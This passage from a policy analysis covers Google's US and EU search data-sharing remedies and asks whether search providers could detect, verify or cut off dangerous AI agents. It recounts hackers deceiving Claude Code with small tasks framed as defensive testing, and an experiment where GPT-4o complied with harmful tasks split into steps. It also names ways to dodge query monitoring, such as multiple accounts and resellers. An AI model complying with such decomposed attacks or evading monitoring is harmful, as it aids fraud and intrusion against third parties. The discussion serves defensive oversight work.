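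In the first year, a rival may use Google's results for at most 40% of its annual US queries. The limit then falls over five years, at a pace the court will set, because Mehta expects rivals to build their own search technology. A rival that handles 1 billion US queries a year could send 400 million of them to Google in the first year. It can choose which queries to send, and would presumably pick those its own index handles badly. The first-year limit should easily cover the 20% or so of queries that are hardest for a new index.

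The judgment restricts syndication in two ways that matter for agents. First, Google only has to answer queries from human users in the United States. "Synthetic queries" don't qualify, but the judgment doesn't define the term. If the analyst in the takeover example uses an assistant made by a Qualified Competitor, the assistant writes all 30 queries on behalf of a human, so it's unclear whether Google has to answer them.

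If queries like these don't qualify, syndication would be of little use to AI companies, which Mehta deliberately included in the remedies. So the court might accept queries that software writes to carry out a person's request, and exclude those it writes for other purposes, such as copying Google's results in bulk. An agent that searches every night without anyone asking would be harder to classify. The licence may settle which queries qualify.

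Second, a Qualified Competitor can't use the licence to answer queries from companies that syndicate its own results, so it couldn't resell Google's live results to other developers. Someone running an open-weight model on a private machine gains no new right to search Google and would still have to use another index or a scraper.

### Who counts as a Qualified Competitor

A company must first be a "Competitor", meaning that it provides, or might start to provide, a general search engine, search text advertisements or a generative AI product in the United States. A principal function of the AI product must be to answer questions on a wide variety of topics from a broad range of public information. ChatGPT clearly fits this description, but an agent that only writes code probably doesn't.

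To become a Qualified Competitor, the company must then pass four tests:

1. It meets data security standards that a Technical Committee of outside experts recommends and the plaintiffs approve.
2. It agrees to regular audits of its data security and privacy by the committee.
3. It shows the plaintiffs, who consult the committee, that it has a plan to invest and compete in or with the markets for general search engines or search text advertisements.
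4. It does not pose a risk to the national security of the United States.

The plaintiffs (the Justice Department and the states that sued Google) apply the tests in consultation with the committee. Google wanted the court to decide whether a company met the standards for security, national security and competition, but Mehta left this to the plaintiffs because they enforce the judgment.

A Qualified Competitor must prove every year that it still qualifies. Google asked for this rule, warning that such valuable data would create enormous incentives for "mischief". The plaintiffs called it red tape and preferred to audit only companies that aroused suspicion. Mehta sided with Google, reasoning that the harm would probably have happened by the time anyone had reason to start an audit. He expected established companies such as Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to renew easily.

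The same argument would support regular checks on companies whose agents use search, although a year is a long time between checks when developers release new models every few months.

Google can object in court to a recommendation to approve a rival, but it can't veto the rival. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) lets Google see the confidential information behind such a recommendation only if Google believes in good faith that it needs the information to decide whether to object. A group of states led by Colorado had wanted to withhold rivals' business plans from Google unless Judge Mehta reviewed them privately and ordered their release.

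### The Technical Committee

The Technical Committee has five members, with expertise in fields such as information retrieval, artificial intelligence, economics and data security. The Justice Department, the Colorado group and Google each choose one member, and those three choose the other two. Google pays the committee's costs. Members can't have worked for Google or a competitor in the six months before their appointment, unless the court makes an exception.

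The committee can interview Google's staff and inspect its documents, systems and source code. It investigates complaints from other companies. It also advises on the privacy safeguards for user data and on how quickly the syndication limit should fall. The plaintiffs or the court makes the final decisions. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026) says a similar body was instrumental in carrying out the remedies against Microsoft two decades ago.

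Few outsiders have had this much access to a large search engine. Experts with the same powers could check whether an index owner was screening its customers or queries for danger as it claimed. This committee can't do this because it monitors only Google's compliance with the judgment, which doesn't require such screening.

### Appeals and delays

In January 2026, Google gave notice that it would appeal and asked the court to pause the data-sharing and syndication remedies during the appeal. Lee-Anne Mulholland, a Google vice president, said the remedies would endanger Americans' privacy and discourage competitors from building their own products. Mehta doesn't appear to have granted the pause, since work on both remedies continued.

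That work has gone slowly. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), filed on May 4, says that the committee's first three members began full work only on March 30. The plaintiffs still had to write the criteria for approving Qualified Competitors and create an application process. They expected data and syndicated results to reach rivals in late fall 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest. User data could take longer, because Google gets up to six months to implement the privacy safeguards after the plaintiffs choose them.

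In August, the two sides were still negotiating the legal protection of the committee's staff and where they could work afterwards, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026). Google later told the trial court that the enforcers' demands went beyond the court's remedies order, as Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reported. So it seems unlikely that any rival had received data or live results under the judgment by early December.

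The plaintiffs have also appealed, seeking stronger remedies. They want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states argue that Google could otherwise still buy its position as the default search engine with profits from its past conduct (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

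Google mainly argues that it won its users by competing fairly. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it told the court, as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). It also directly challenges the data-sharing and syndication remedies, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Amicus Brief*, which supports the plaintiffs.

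Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as December 9 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). If Google overturns the monopoly ruling, it should escape the whole judgment. If it wins only on the remedies, it might no longer have to share data or results, but could still face limits on its contracts with phone and browser makers. If the plaintiffs win on default payments, rival search engines could gain users, but developers would get no new right to Google's results.

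### What Google must share in the European Union

Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law regulating the largest online platforms, requires Google to give other search engines anonymised search data on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Google at first had considerable freedom to decide how to comply. Tech Policy Press' *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* argues that Google used this freedom to undermine the duty, and supports the US judgment's decision to put the committee and plaintiffs in charge instead.

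Google's first dataset left out between 90% and 100% of unique search queries, and Google refused to supply it to AI chatbots, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Almost no one used the data. After two years of talks, the Commission adopted a decision on July 16, 2026, specifying what Google must do.

Google must now share data on what people search for, how it ranks the results, and which results they view and click. The Commission doesn't require it to share its index, its algorithms or live results. The data must be at least seven days old, and each recipient can get it for up to five years. A chatbot's owner could use it to learn which pages people find helpful, but not to answer a question about yesterday's court ruling. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* that recipients will get daily records that give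 locations by NUTS 3 region, the smallest region the EU uses for statistics.

Google must anonymise the data in three main steps:

1. It removes usernames, IP addresses, exact times and other details, so that recipients can't easily tell which queries came from the same person.
2. It deletes queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as full names, passwords and street addresses.
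3. It generalises or deletes records until every user belongs to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. For 95% of users, the group has at least 29,000 people.

These steps protect privacy, but they remove many of the queries that would be most useful for research agents. Queries about an obscure company or chemical compound are more likely to contain rare terms, so a new index owner would learn least about the searches it finds hardest. The data would also be nearly useless for spotting dangerous agents, because recipients can't follow one user's searches and Google must exclude invalid traffic, which probably includes many automated queries.

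The price is based on Google's cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a reasonable return on the extra capital this requires. Google may charge a further margin in exceptional cases, for instance to a very large search engine, but never to small and medium-sized companies. Recipients split the recurring common costs equally each year. With five recipients, each would pay €200,000 of every €1 million Google added to these costs.

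### Who can get the European data

Online search engines can apply, and the Commission includes AI chatbots that can search. An applicant must meet all of these conditions:

- It has offered online search in the EU for at least two consecutive years, or it is less than two years old and has raised more than €50 million.
- Its search service had an average of at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year.
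- It is not under EU sanctions or under the control of a country that poses a serious and structural risk to cybersecurity or data protection.
- It will process the data in the European Economic Area or protect it equally well elsewhere.

Most independent agent developers would fail these tests. A company that sells search only through an API might also fail them, since it could have thousands of business customers but very few users of its own.

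Google checks whether applicants meet the Commission's eligibility criteria. An independent auditor must then confirm that the applicant has adequate safeguards before it gets any data. The recipient must pass another audit within six months and one every year after that, and the Commission can order extra audits if it has concerns.

Recipients may use the data only to improve their search services, including the retrieval systems that ground a chatbot's answers. They may not use it to train general-purpose AI models, profile consumers or systematically replicate Google's results. The contract also requires them to keep the data separate from other datasets and limit how long they store it, and bars them from passing it on or trying to identify users.

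Google had to publish information about the programme by the end of August and to offer template licences and sample data in September. Schwartz (2026), in *Google European Search Dataset Licensing Program*, reported on August 31 that Google had added details to the programme's page. The finished dataset was due in November, and the prices are due in January 2027, when licensing can begin.

That start date could be delayed. On September 29, Google sued the Commission and asked an EU court to suspend the order while the case continues, as The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reported. Google says the order puts privacy at risk.

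### DuckDuckGo's complaint about audits

In October 2026, DuckDuckGo complained that its own use of the data would face external audits while Google's figures would not. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* that the complaint concerns Google's own figures for its costs and for the effects of its privacy filters. The costs determine the price of the data, and the filters determine how much useful data is left. DuckDuckGo has good reason to want an external audit, because Google's first dataset contained almost no unique queries.

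The Commission has some oversight. Google must send it cost estimates and technical information about the software that detects personal data, and the Commission took part in several rounds of testing before its decision. This is weaker than an independent audit because the Commission relies partly on what Google chooses to send, whereas the US committee can inspect Google's systems directly.

A safety scheme would have the same problem if index owners reported their own results. A company might say it had refused every dangerous customer, and regulators would need a way to find any it had missed.

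### How far Google can still refuse

Both regimes limit Google's ability to refuse to supply rivals. Google refused to supply OpenAI in 2024 for competitive reasons. Under the US judgment, it couldn't do so again if OpenAI became a Qualified Competitor. In the EU, Google must offer the data to every search engine that meets the conditions.

Google can still act against a US rival that it believes in good faith has broken the syndication agreement, as long as it notifies the Technical Committee at the same time. For syndicated advertisements, Google must give the plaintiffs advance notice and time to object. If they go to court, it must wait at least two weeks unless the court rules sooner. In an emergency, Google could therefore suspend a rival's search results faster than the rival's syndicated advertisements, if the agreement allowed this.

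The larger obstacle is that Google can't freely add safety terms to the agreement. Its restrictions on how a Qualified Competitor uses the results can't be stricter than the least restrictive terms in any syndication agreement it had on December 5, 2025. Suppose Google wanted licensees to have a person approve any email an agent sends after a search. It could require this only if its most permissive contract already did, which seems very unlikely.

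The judgment also limits what Google can learn about a rival's users. The rival decides how much to reveal, except that Google may require information it needs to run the service, detect spam and abuse, or obey the law. Google can't ask the rival for more than it asks of its other syndication customers. "Abuse" might include some dangerous uses of agents, but it appears next to spam and may mean only misuse of the search service itself. The judgment also strictly limits Google's ability to keep syndicated queries or use them for its own products, so Google might be unable to build a long record of an agent's searches.

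These limits apply only to Google's dealings with approved rivals, called Qualified Competitors. Microsoft and Brave can still choose their customers, and Google can still refuse an ordinary developer who wants to buy search for an agent. The companies therefore keep most of their power to refuse dangerous agents, except over agents that get Google's results through a Qualified Competitor.

### Whether unsafe AI could be a reason for exclusion

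Neither regime lists unsafe AI behaviour as a reason to exclude a company. The table shows how far the existing reasons could cover it. The last column is an interpretation, since no court or regulator has ruled on the question.

| Reason for exclusion | Who decides | Could it cover dangerous AI? |
|---|---|---|
| US: poor data security | Plaintiffs, advised by the committee | Only if the AI endangered the shared data |
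| US: no plan to compete | Plaintiffs, advised by the committee | No |
| US: national security risk | Plaintiffs, advised by the committee | Possibly, for the most serious dangers |
| US: breach of the syndication agreement | Google, which must notify the committee | Only if the behaviour broke one of its terms |
| EU: sanctions or high-risk foreign control | Google, using the Commission's criteria | No |
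| EU: failed audit | Independent auditor | Only if the company misused or exposed the data |
| EU: public security | Commission | Possibly, for the most serious dangers |

National security is the most promising ground for excluding a company in the United States, because the judgment doesn't define it. The plaintiffs could argue that a company was a risk if its assistant repeatedly helped people make biological weapons or attack power grids, and they could raise this at each yearly renewal. Google or the company might ask the court to rule that the test concerns only matters such as foreign control. Excluding a company because its agents helped people commit fraud or stalk someone would be much harder, since these crimes, though serious, aren't usually threats to national security.

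The European Commission can exempt Google from sharing data with a particular company on grounds of public security, either at Google's request or on its own initiative. But exclusion would be a weak sanction, because the company would lose only data that is at least a week old, and its agents could search as before.

A US company would lose more, because it would be cut off from the live results it receives under the judgment. But the 40% limit means it would already be answering most of its US queries some other way. Both regimes also exclude whole companies. If one customer of a large assistant used it to plan an attack, excluding the assistant's owner would worsen search for millions of other people and might not stop the customer.

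The court could add a safety test to the judgment if one of the parties asked, and the Commission will review its measures every two years. But both regimes exist to promote competition. Mehta rejected several proposed remedies because the plaintiffs hadn't justified them with evidence, and a rule about dangerous agents would have little to do with how Google kept its monopoly. A new law would be a firmer basis for a safety test. Legislators could copy the security standards, audits and yearly renewals, but require a company to show that its agents are safe instead of that it has a plan to compete.

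## Could search providers detect dangerous agents from their queries?

A search provider, meaning any firm that sells results through a retrieval API, could rarely recognise a dangerous agent from a single query. It would have a better chance if it tracked each account's queries for weeks. However, resellers send many customers' queries through one account, and several providers promise paying customers that they won't store any queries. Keeping logs to detect dangerous agents would also let police find out what innocent people had searched for.

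### What a provider can see

Suppose a criminal tells an agent to defraud a manufacturer with a fake invoice. The agent searches for the names of the company's finance staff, the format of its email addresses, its main suppliers, and the dates of a conference that its finance director will attend. The search provider can read all four queries. It also knows when each one arrived, how many other queries the account sent, and who pays for the account.

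The text of the queries shows an interest in one company's staff and payments. Their timing might show that software is sending them, but that is normal for a service sold to agents. Their volume may be more informative, since an account that ran the same four searches on 300 manufacturers could be preparing a campaign. The account record may include a registered use that doesn't match the queries.

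However, a salesperson's agent might make exactly the same searches, and so might the agent of a consultant whom the manufacturer had hired to test its defences. The instruction at the start and the email at the end distinguish the criminal, but the search provider sees neither, as in the takeover example. The provider also doesn't see what the agent does with a browser or a code runner. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) describes this limit for tool providers in general.

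Some queries reveal more. *What is Zero Data Retention and why does it matter*, from Linkup, another search provider, warns that agents' queries can contain personal data, health information or confidential business facts. A careless agent might even include part of its instructions. But a criminal who expected monitoring could tell the agent to keep its queries short and unremarkable.

### Why flagging single queries fails

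Dangerous queries are hard to detect when they are rare. Suppose a provider handles a billion queries a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and its detector catches 99% of the dangerous queries and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it would catch 99 dangerous queries and wrongly flag about a million harmless ones. These assumed error rates are optimistic, since a harmless query and a dangerous one may use the same words.

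The detector would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous queries each day. It would also flag about a million harmless ones, so only about one alert in 10,000 would be real. If checking an alert took one minute, the provider would need nearly 2,100 people working eight-hour days, and each would see a real alert about once every 21 working days. After so many false alarms, they might well dismiss it.

Detecting every dangerous query instead of 99% of them would barely improve the odds that an alert is real. Those odds equal the odds that a random query is dangerous, multiplied by the detection rate and divided by the false-alarm rate. In this example, they are about 1/10,000,000 × 0.99/0.001, or roughly 1 to 10,000. To get as many real alerts as false ones, the provider would have to cut its false-alarm rate from one in a thousand to about one in ten million.

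### Judging accounts instead

Now suppose the provider judges accounts, and 100 of its million accounts are dangerous. If its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest, it would flag 90 dangerous accounts and about 100 innocent ones, so nearly half of its alerts would be real. If each review took an hour, 24 people could review all the flagged accounts in a working day.

Most of the improvement comes from counting accounts instead of queries. In this example, one account in 10,000 is dangerous, compared with one query in ten million, which makes the odds that an alert is real 1,000 times better. The lower false-alarm rate improves those odds another tenfold. Even if the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent accounts, as the first one did with queries, 90 of about 1,090 alerts would be real, and a large company could still review that many.

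A lower false-alarm rate is also more plausible when the detector flags accounts rather than single queries, because it can wait for several suspicious signs. The fraudster's search for a conference is weak evidence by itself, but stronger if the same account has spent two weeks looking up finance directors, their travel and their suppliers' invoices.

This approach requires the provider to keep a record of what each account did, and each account to belong to one user or project. The provider must also measure how often its detector is wrong. By a statistical rule of thumb, if a test on n innocent accounts produces no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, the provider would therefore need to test about 30,000 accounts it knew to be innocent and get no false alarms. Measuring the detection rate would be harder, because the provider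 would know of few dangerous accounts to test.

False alarms would also fall unevenly on customers. Vaccine researchers, fraud investigators and journalists look up the same things as the people the detector is meant to catch, so it would probably flag them repeatedly. A reviewer would often have to ask who the customer was and what the project was for.

### How pooling and zero data retention get in the way

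A reseller can make the second calculation impossible for the index owner. Suppose a reseller serves 5,000 developers, including the fraudster, who each make 1,000 searches a day. The index owner sees 5 million queries a day from one account, and only 0.02% of them come from the fraudster. Its detector will either miss the fraudster or flag the whole account, which includes 4,999 other developers. The reseller could judge each developer separately, but only if it kept records of their searches.

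Large model providers pool their users in the same way. OpenAI, for example, removes identifiers before it sends queries to Bing. In its data processing agreement for API customers, Brave (2025) treats their queries as data that doesn't relate to any identifiable person. By contrast, Microsoft's terms for Grounding with Bing make Microsoft and the customer independent controllers of personal data under EU privacy law, so Microsoft has its own legal responsibility for how it uses the data.

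What a provider stores limits how long it could follow an account. Brave's *Privacy policy* allows it to keep API query logs for 90 days and lists preventing abuse of the API among the reasons. That would be long enough to notice the fraudster's two weeks of research, although "abuse" here may mean little more than excessive use. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google keeps queries from Grounding with Google Search for up to three days for debugging and doesn't link them to any customer, so it couldn't use that log to follow an account.

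Many companies want their suppliers to keep even less, and zero data retention is now a common option for business customers:

| Service | Who can get zero data retention |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Web IQ | Managed Azure customers in regulated industries |
| Grounding with Google Search | Nobody, though Google recommends a separate service, Web Grounding for Enterprise |
| Brave | Enterprise customers, subject to Brave's legal obligations |
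| Exa | Customers on its Growth and Enterprise plans |
| You.com | Customers with enterprise agreements, on request |
| Parallel | Customers on its plans for large businesses |

Bryk (2025) announced zero data retention at Exa in *Zero Data Retention across Exa Search Products*, five months before Brave's January 2026 claim to be the only search API with true zero data retention. Bryk adds that a provider can't honestly offer this unless its subprocessors also store nothing. A service that scrapes Google or Bing can't promise that, because it doesn't control what the search engine keeps.

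A provider that stores nothing can still check each query as it arrives. Chan and colleagues compare this to a messaging app that deletes harmful messages automatically without keeping anyone's chat history. But the provider would have to judge each query on its own, so it would get the million false alarms from the first calculation.

A provider might get around this by keeping a running risk score for each account and discarding the queries. It is unclear whether its contracts would allow that. You.com promises on its *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)* page not to keep the content of requests and responses, which may still allow it to keep a score. Linkup argues that even anonymised logs count as retained data, and a customer who agreed would probably object to a score.

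Zero data retention may protect fewer criminals than it seems to. Most of these providers reserve it for customers with business contracts, who have usually identified themselves. A lone developer who buys Brave's search with a credit card would still be in the 90-day log. But if the developer goes through a reseller that has bought zero data retention, there might be no record at either company.

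### Intent spread over many requests

Criminals already split harmful projects into requests that look harmless. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. The hackers gave the model small tasks that each seemed innocent, and told it that it was running defensive tests for a cybersecurity firm. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in September, banned the accounts as it identified them, and spent ten days working out the scale of the operation.

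Some of the attacks succeeded even though Anthropic could read the hackers' instructions and the model's replies. If the agent had used a web index, the search provider would have seen only what the hackers looked up about their targets before the attacks. It would have been very hard to tell from those searches that the hackers were not the security firm they were pretending to be.

A 2025 experiment by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues gives more reason to judge a series of requests together. They split harmful tasks into harmless-looking steps, and GPT-4o complied with most of them. A small monitoring model that read the steps in order and assessed where they were leading stopped more than 90% of these attacks.

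This supports judging whole accounts rather than single queries, but it probably overstates how well a search provider would do. The monitor could read the steps themselves, which all belonged to the same task. A search provider would have to pick out the fraudster's four queries from everything else on the account, without the text that connected them.

### What search providers could add

When an agent runs on a hosted model, the model provider can usually notice danger more easily than the search provider, because it sees the whole conversation and often keeps it for a while. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, according to Physea Labs' *How long do vendors keep your data* (2026). Some model providers also exclude agents from privacy options that limit data storage. Mistral's *Zero data retention* explains that the option doesn't apply to its agents or conversations,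 because those services have to store data to work.

A search provider might still notice something that each model provider missed. Chan and colleagues point out that a user could build an agent from several companies' models, so that none of those companies sees enough to worry about. If all the agent's searches went through one account, the search provider might be the only company to see them together.

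Search providers could add the most when someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and restricting AI systems in use, and companies already sell the basic technology for 15 of them. Ansari finds that these methods work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability, and treats open-weight models on people's own hardware as a gap in coverage. A criminal who runs the model privately is both the user and the operator, so there is no separate company to cooperate.

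A developer who buys search directly from an index owner would also be easier to judge by account. Their searches aren't mixed with those of a reseller's other customers, so the index owner could follow them from week to week. The developer could evade this by opening more accounts. Ansari lists queries spread over many false identities among the threats to such monitoring, and at current search prices, a fraudster could easily afford to divide the work among ten accounts at three providers. Verifying the identity of account holders would make this harder.

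Search logs may be more useful for solving crimes than for preventing them. Once the manufacturer has received the fake invoice, investigators could ask each search provider which accounts had recently looked up the finance director and the conference. Perhaps only two or three had. This largely avoids false alarms because the investigators start from a known crime. But privacy advocates worry most about this kind of request.

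### Search logs and the police

People reveal a lot about themselves through their searches, even without their names attached. In August 2006, AOL released about 20 million queries from some 650,000 users for research, with numbers in place of names. New York Times reporters soon identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, partly because she had searched for local landscapers and for people who shared her surname. They could do this because AOL had grouped the queries by user, as a search provider would have to do to judge accounts.

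Earlier that year, the US government had demanded two months of users' queries and billions of web addresses from Google. Google refused, though several other companies had complied. A federal judge then excluded the queries from the demand and cut the number of addresses to 50,000, according to *Google Wins (For The Most Part) Against DOJ* (Battelle, 2006).

Police now use narrower demands, called keyword warrants, to identify everyone who searched for a particular term. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes how Google responds to them. Google staff turn the warrant into a text query, such as a street address, and run it against billions of daily records from Search and Maps. The matches usually include longer searches that contain the same words. Google removes the account identifiers and gives police the list, which can show the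 full query, the time, the searcher's approximate location and the results. Police choose the entries that seem relevant, and Google then identifies those users, sometimes only after a second warrant.

Two state supreme courts have reached different conclusions about these warrants. In *People v. Seymour*, police investigating a fatal house fire in Colorado found five IP addresses from which people had searched for the house's address in the two weeks before the fire. The court held that obtaining these records counted as a search under the state constitution, but that its scope was reasonable because the search terms filtered out nearly everyone in Google's database.

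In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, Pennsylvania police investigating a kidnapping and rape found the defendant through a record of a search for the victim's address. WHYY's *Police are finding suspects based on their online searches* reported that the state's supreme court upheld the warrant. The lead opinion went further than Colorado's court, reasoning that people who use a search engine choose to give their queries to a third party, so they can't reasonably expect ordinary searches to stay private from the police. On that view, the US Constitution might not require police to get a warrant for those records.

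The US Supreme Court weakened this reasoning in June 2026 when it decided *Chatrie v. United States* by six votes to three. Police had found a bank robber by demanding Google's location records for phones near the bank. Although the robber had chosen to turn on Google's location history, the court ruled that obtaining the records was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Looking something up online seems just as ordinary, but the court didn't rule on keyword warrants, and the Congressional Research Service considers the question unsettled.

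The Pennsylvania court's reasoning also applies poorly to agents. When a person asks an agent to research a company, the agent writes the queries, and the person may never see them. Someone could therefore appear on a list of people who had searched for a crime victim's address without having typed it. Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that police could also ask AI companies to identify everyone who had entered a particular prompt (reported in Abdalla and Ross, 2026, *Exploring the Human Rights Implications of “Reverse Searches” Across Jurisdictions*).

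These demands can reach many innocent people. Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026) describes a 2023 warrant for the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the Democratic and Republican headquarters before someone planted pipe bombs there. Google called the warrant "grossly overbroad". According to Aldrete's *Google challenges Las Vegas police's warrant as an "illegal general warrant"* (2026), the company is now fighting a Las Vegas keyword warrant in a murder case.

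Monitoring for dangerous agents would be broader than any of these warrants. A keyword warrant requires a crime and a judge's approval, whereas a detector would examine every customer's searches before anyone had done anything wrong. If a government ordered search providers to do this, a US court might well treat the monitoring as a government search.

### Ways to limit the intrusion

The simplest protection is to delete queries sooner, since police can't obtain what a company no longer has. In 2023, Google announced that it would keep location history for three months by default, down from 18 months, and store it on people's own phones. Some observers expected this to make location warrants much less useful. A search provider could do something similar, but a short limit would also help criminals who spread out their searches. If the provider deleted everything after three days, an agent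 that researched its target once a week would look new each time.

With automated screening, no person reads most of the queries. A provider could also set a threshold, storing an account's queries only after software had found several suspicious signs. In the hypothetical with a million accounts, staff would look at about 190 (0.02%). If software flagged single queries instead, staff would have to read about a million harmless ones every day, so flagging accounts is both more accurate and less intrusive. Chan and colleagues cite a precedent from finance, where the US regulator of derivatives markets collects identifying information on traders whose transactions exceed a set size.

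Even with the threshold, software would examine everyone's searches, and people who knew this might avoid sensitive subjects. A provider could reduce that effect by looking only for a short published list of serious dangers, such as biological weapons and attacks on power grids, but it would then miss the fake invoice.

Courts could control what happens after an alert. A law might require a judge's order before a provider told police who held a flagged account, and a second order before it handed over the account's other searches. Utah law already restricts keyword warrants. Google's two-step practice is a partial model, but the AOL release shows that removing names from the first list may not hide who is on it.

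Providers can also challenge demands that go too far. Abdalla and Ross report that Google contested more than 3,000 location warrants after an earlier ruling in *Chatrie*, and that police withdrew about half. A small search company probably couldn't afford to contest that many, so its customers would depend more on the law and on how little data the company had stored to protect them.

Waiting for a judge could let the fraudster's agent finish its work. Chan and colleagues suggest pausing a suspicious action until someone confirms that the user approved it, much as banks suspend accounts when they suspect fraud. A search provider could pause an account immediately and wait for a court order before revealing who owns it. An innocent customer might be unable to search for a few hours, but the police would not learn the customer's name.

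## Could access be limited to verified customers and withdrawn from dangerous agents?

Search providers could verify their customers and cut off dangerous ones, but much of the market is moving away from this. At least five providers, including Brave, now sell searches to any program with a digital wallet, without requiring an account. Verification would make it harder for a fraudster to return after losing access. It would help less when a verified customer's agents misbehave.

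### Tool providers as gatekeepers

Chan and colleagues (2024) suggest that companies could refuse to let agents use their tools without an identifier, which is a label on an agent's requests. At a minimum, the identifier shows that the request comes from software. It can also show which agent made the request, who deployed it and which safety tests its model has passed. A bank, for example, might accept only agents with identifiers from deployers it trusts.

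Applied to search, the argument needs five premises:

1. Dangerous agents need the search provider's results.
2. The provider can recognise agents and refuse them.
3. Refusal would lead developers to adopt identifiers.
4. An identifier makes an agent safer, or its operator easier to find.
5. The cost to privacy and competition is acceptable.

Dangerous agents need search for some tasks, such as finding a company's finance staff, but not for others, such as attacking a system they have already entered.

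Recognising agents is harder because, as Chan and colleagues warn, an agent could avoid the API and use a service's ordinary website as a person would. They suggest better tests for telling software from people, or proof of identity for high-risk actions, though an agent might use forged or stolen documents. They also expect many developers to keep using APIs for convenience. That is probably right for businesses, but a fraudster would put up with some inconvenience. In search, the problem arises mainly on free public search pages, because only software calls retrieval APIs.

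Refusing access would change developers' behaviour only if most large providers did it. Even then, developers might adopt identifiers that mean very little. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates to websites, as a model for spreading identifiers widely. But a basic website certificate, which fraudsters can also get, shows only that someone controls a domain.

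A certificate that promises more can also mislead. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it. Careless certification of agents could likewise attract the worst developers.

The last premise is the most doubtful for a general index. If useful tools accepted only agents from certified deployers, people would have to use those deployers, even ones that kept excessive records. The 2024 paper suggests reducing this harm by requiring identifiers only for high-risk tools, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens. A web index is very different from such tools because nearly all searches are harmless. The paper also suggests that courts could count the use of identifiers in a developer's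 favour when deciding liability, which would suit search better because nobody would lose access.

The 2025 paper adds ways to shape what agents do and to respond when they cause harm. One is a separate channel for agents, which a company could close in an emergency while people kept using its service. A retrieval API already works like this. Another is a system for reporting incidents, which would be especially useful for agents on private machines because nobody else is watching them. A third is reversing harmful actions, as a bank can sometimes do with a payment. A search provider can't take back results an agent has already received, such as a list of finance staff, so withdrawing access can stop only further research.

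### Know-your-customer rules for banks and clouds

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a provider to verify who its customers are before serving them. To open an account for someone, a US bank must collect the person's name, date of birth, address and an identification number, and verify their identity. If the customer is a company, the bank generally must also identify anyone who owns at least a quarter of it. The bank must then monitor the account and report suspicious transactions to the Treasury without telling the customer.

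These rules suit banks better than search providers. A bank handles the stolen money, whereas a search provider sees only some of the research behind a fraud. The rules also cover nearly all banks, so a customer that one bank rejects will face the same questions at the next. And a bank usually earns enough from an account to pay for the checks. If an identity check cost $2, a provider charging half a cent per search would have to sell 400 searches to recover that.

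Banks also show how KYC can go wrong. Criminals open accounts through shell companies or pay other people to lend their names. Some banks have closed the accounts of whole groups of customers, such as small money-transfer firms and charities working in war zones, because checking them cost too much. A search provider facing penalties might likewise refuse every customer who asks about biology or computer security.

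The closest US precedent in computing is a rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. It would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. Companies would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would have let the department restrict service to particular customers or countries.

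The rule doesn't appear to have become final. The requirement to report AI training came from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks were based on an order that Trump signed in January 2021, so the revocation didn't remove their legal basis.

The rule would not have covered search even if the department had adopted it, because it applied to services on which customers can run their own software, and a retrieval API only answers queries. It could still have helped identify a foreign criminal who ran an agent on a rented machine. Its treatment of resellers would be worth copying, because an index owner usually can't see a reseller's customers.

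### How an agent can show who runs it

An API key shows a search provider which account sent a query, but not which agent or person was behind it. Website operators know even less about a visiting agent. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the problem as intermediaries hiding the user from the server.

The most widely used solution for websites is Web Bot Auth, which lets an agent sign its requests. The agent's operator holds a private key and publishes a matching public key at an address it controls. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the public key's address. The website fetches the public key, checks the signature, and can then block or limit all requests linked to that address.

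Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, wrote the draft standard, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). They write that a valid signature doesn't show who operates an agent or "whether the Agent is benign". An operator with a bad reputation can move to a new address, and the protocol doesn't try to prevent this because it is meant for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. Meunier and Major also advise against giving individuals their own keys, since websites could use the keys to track them.

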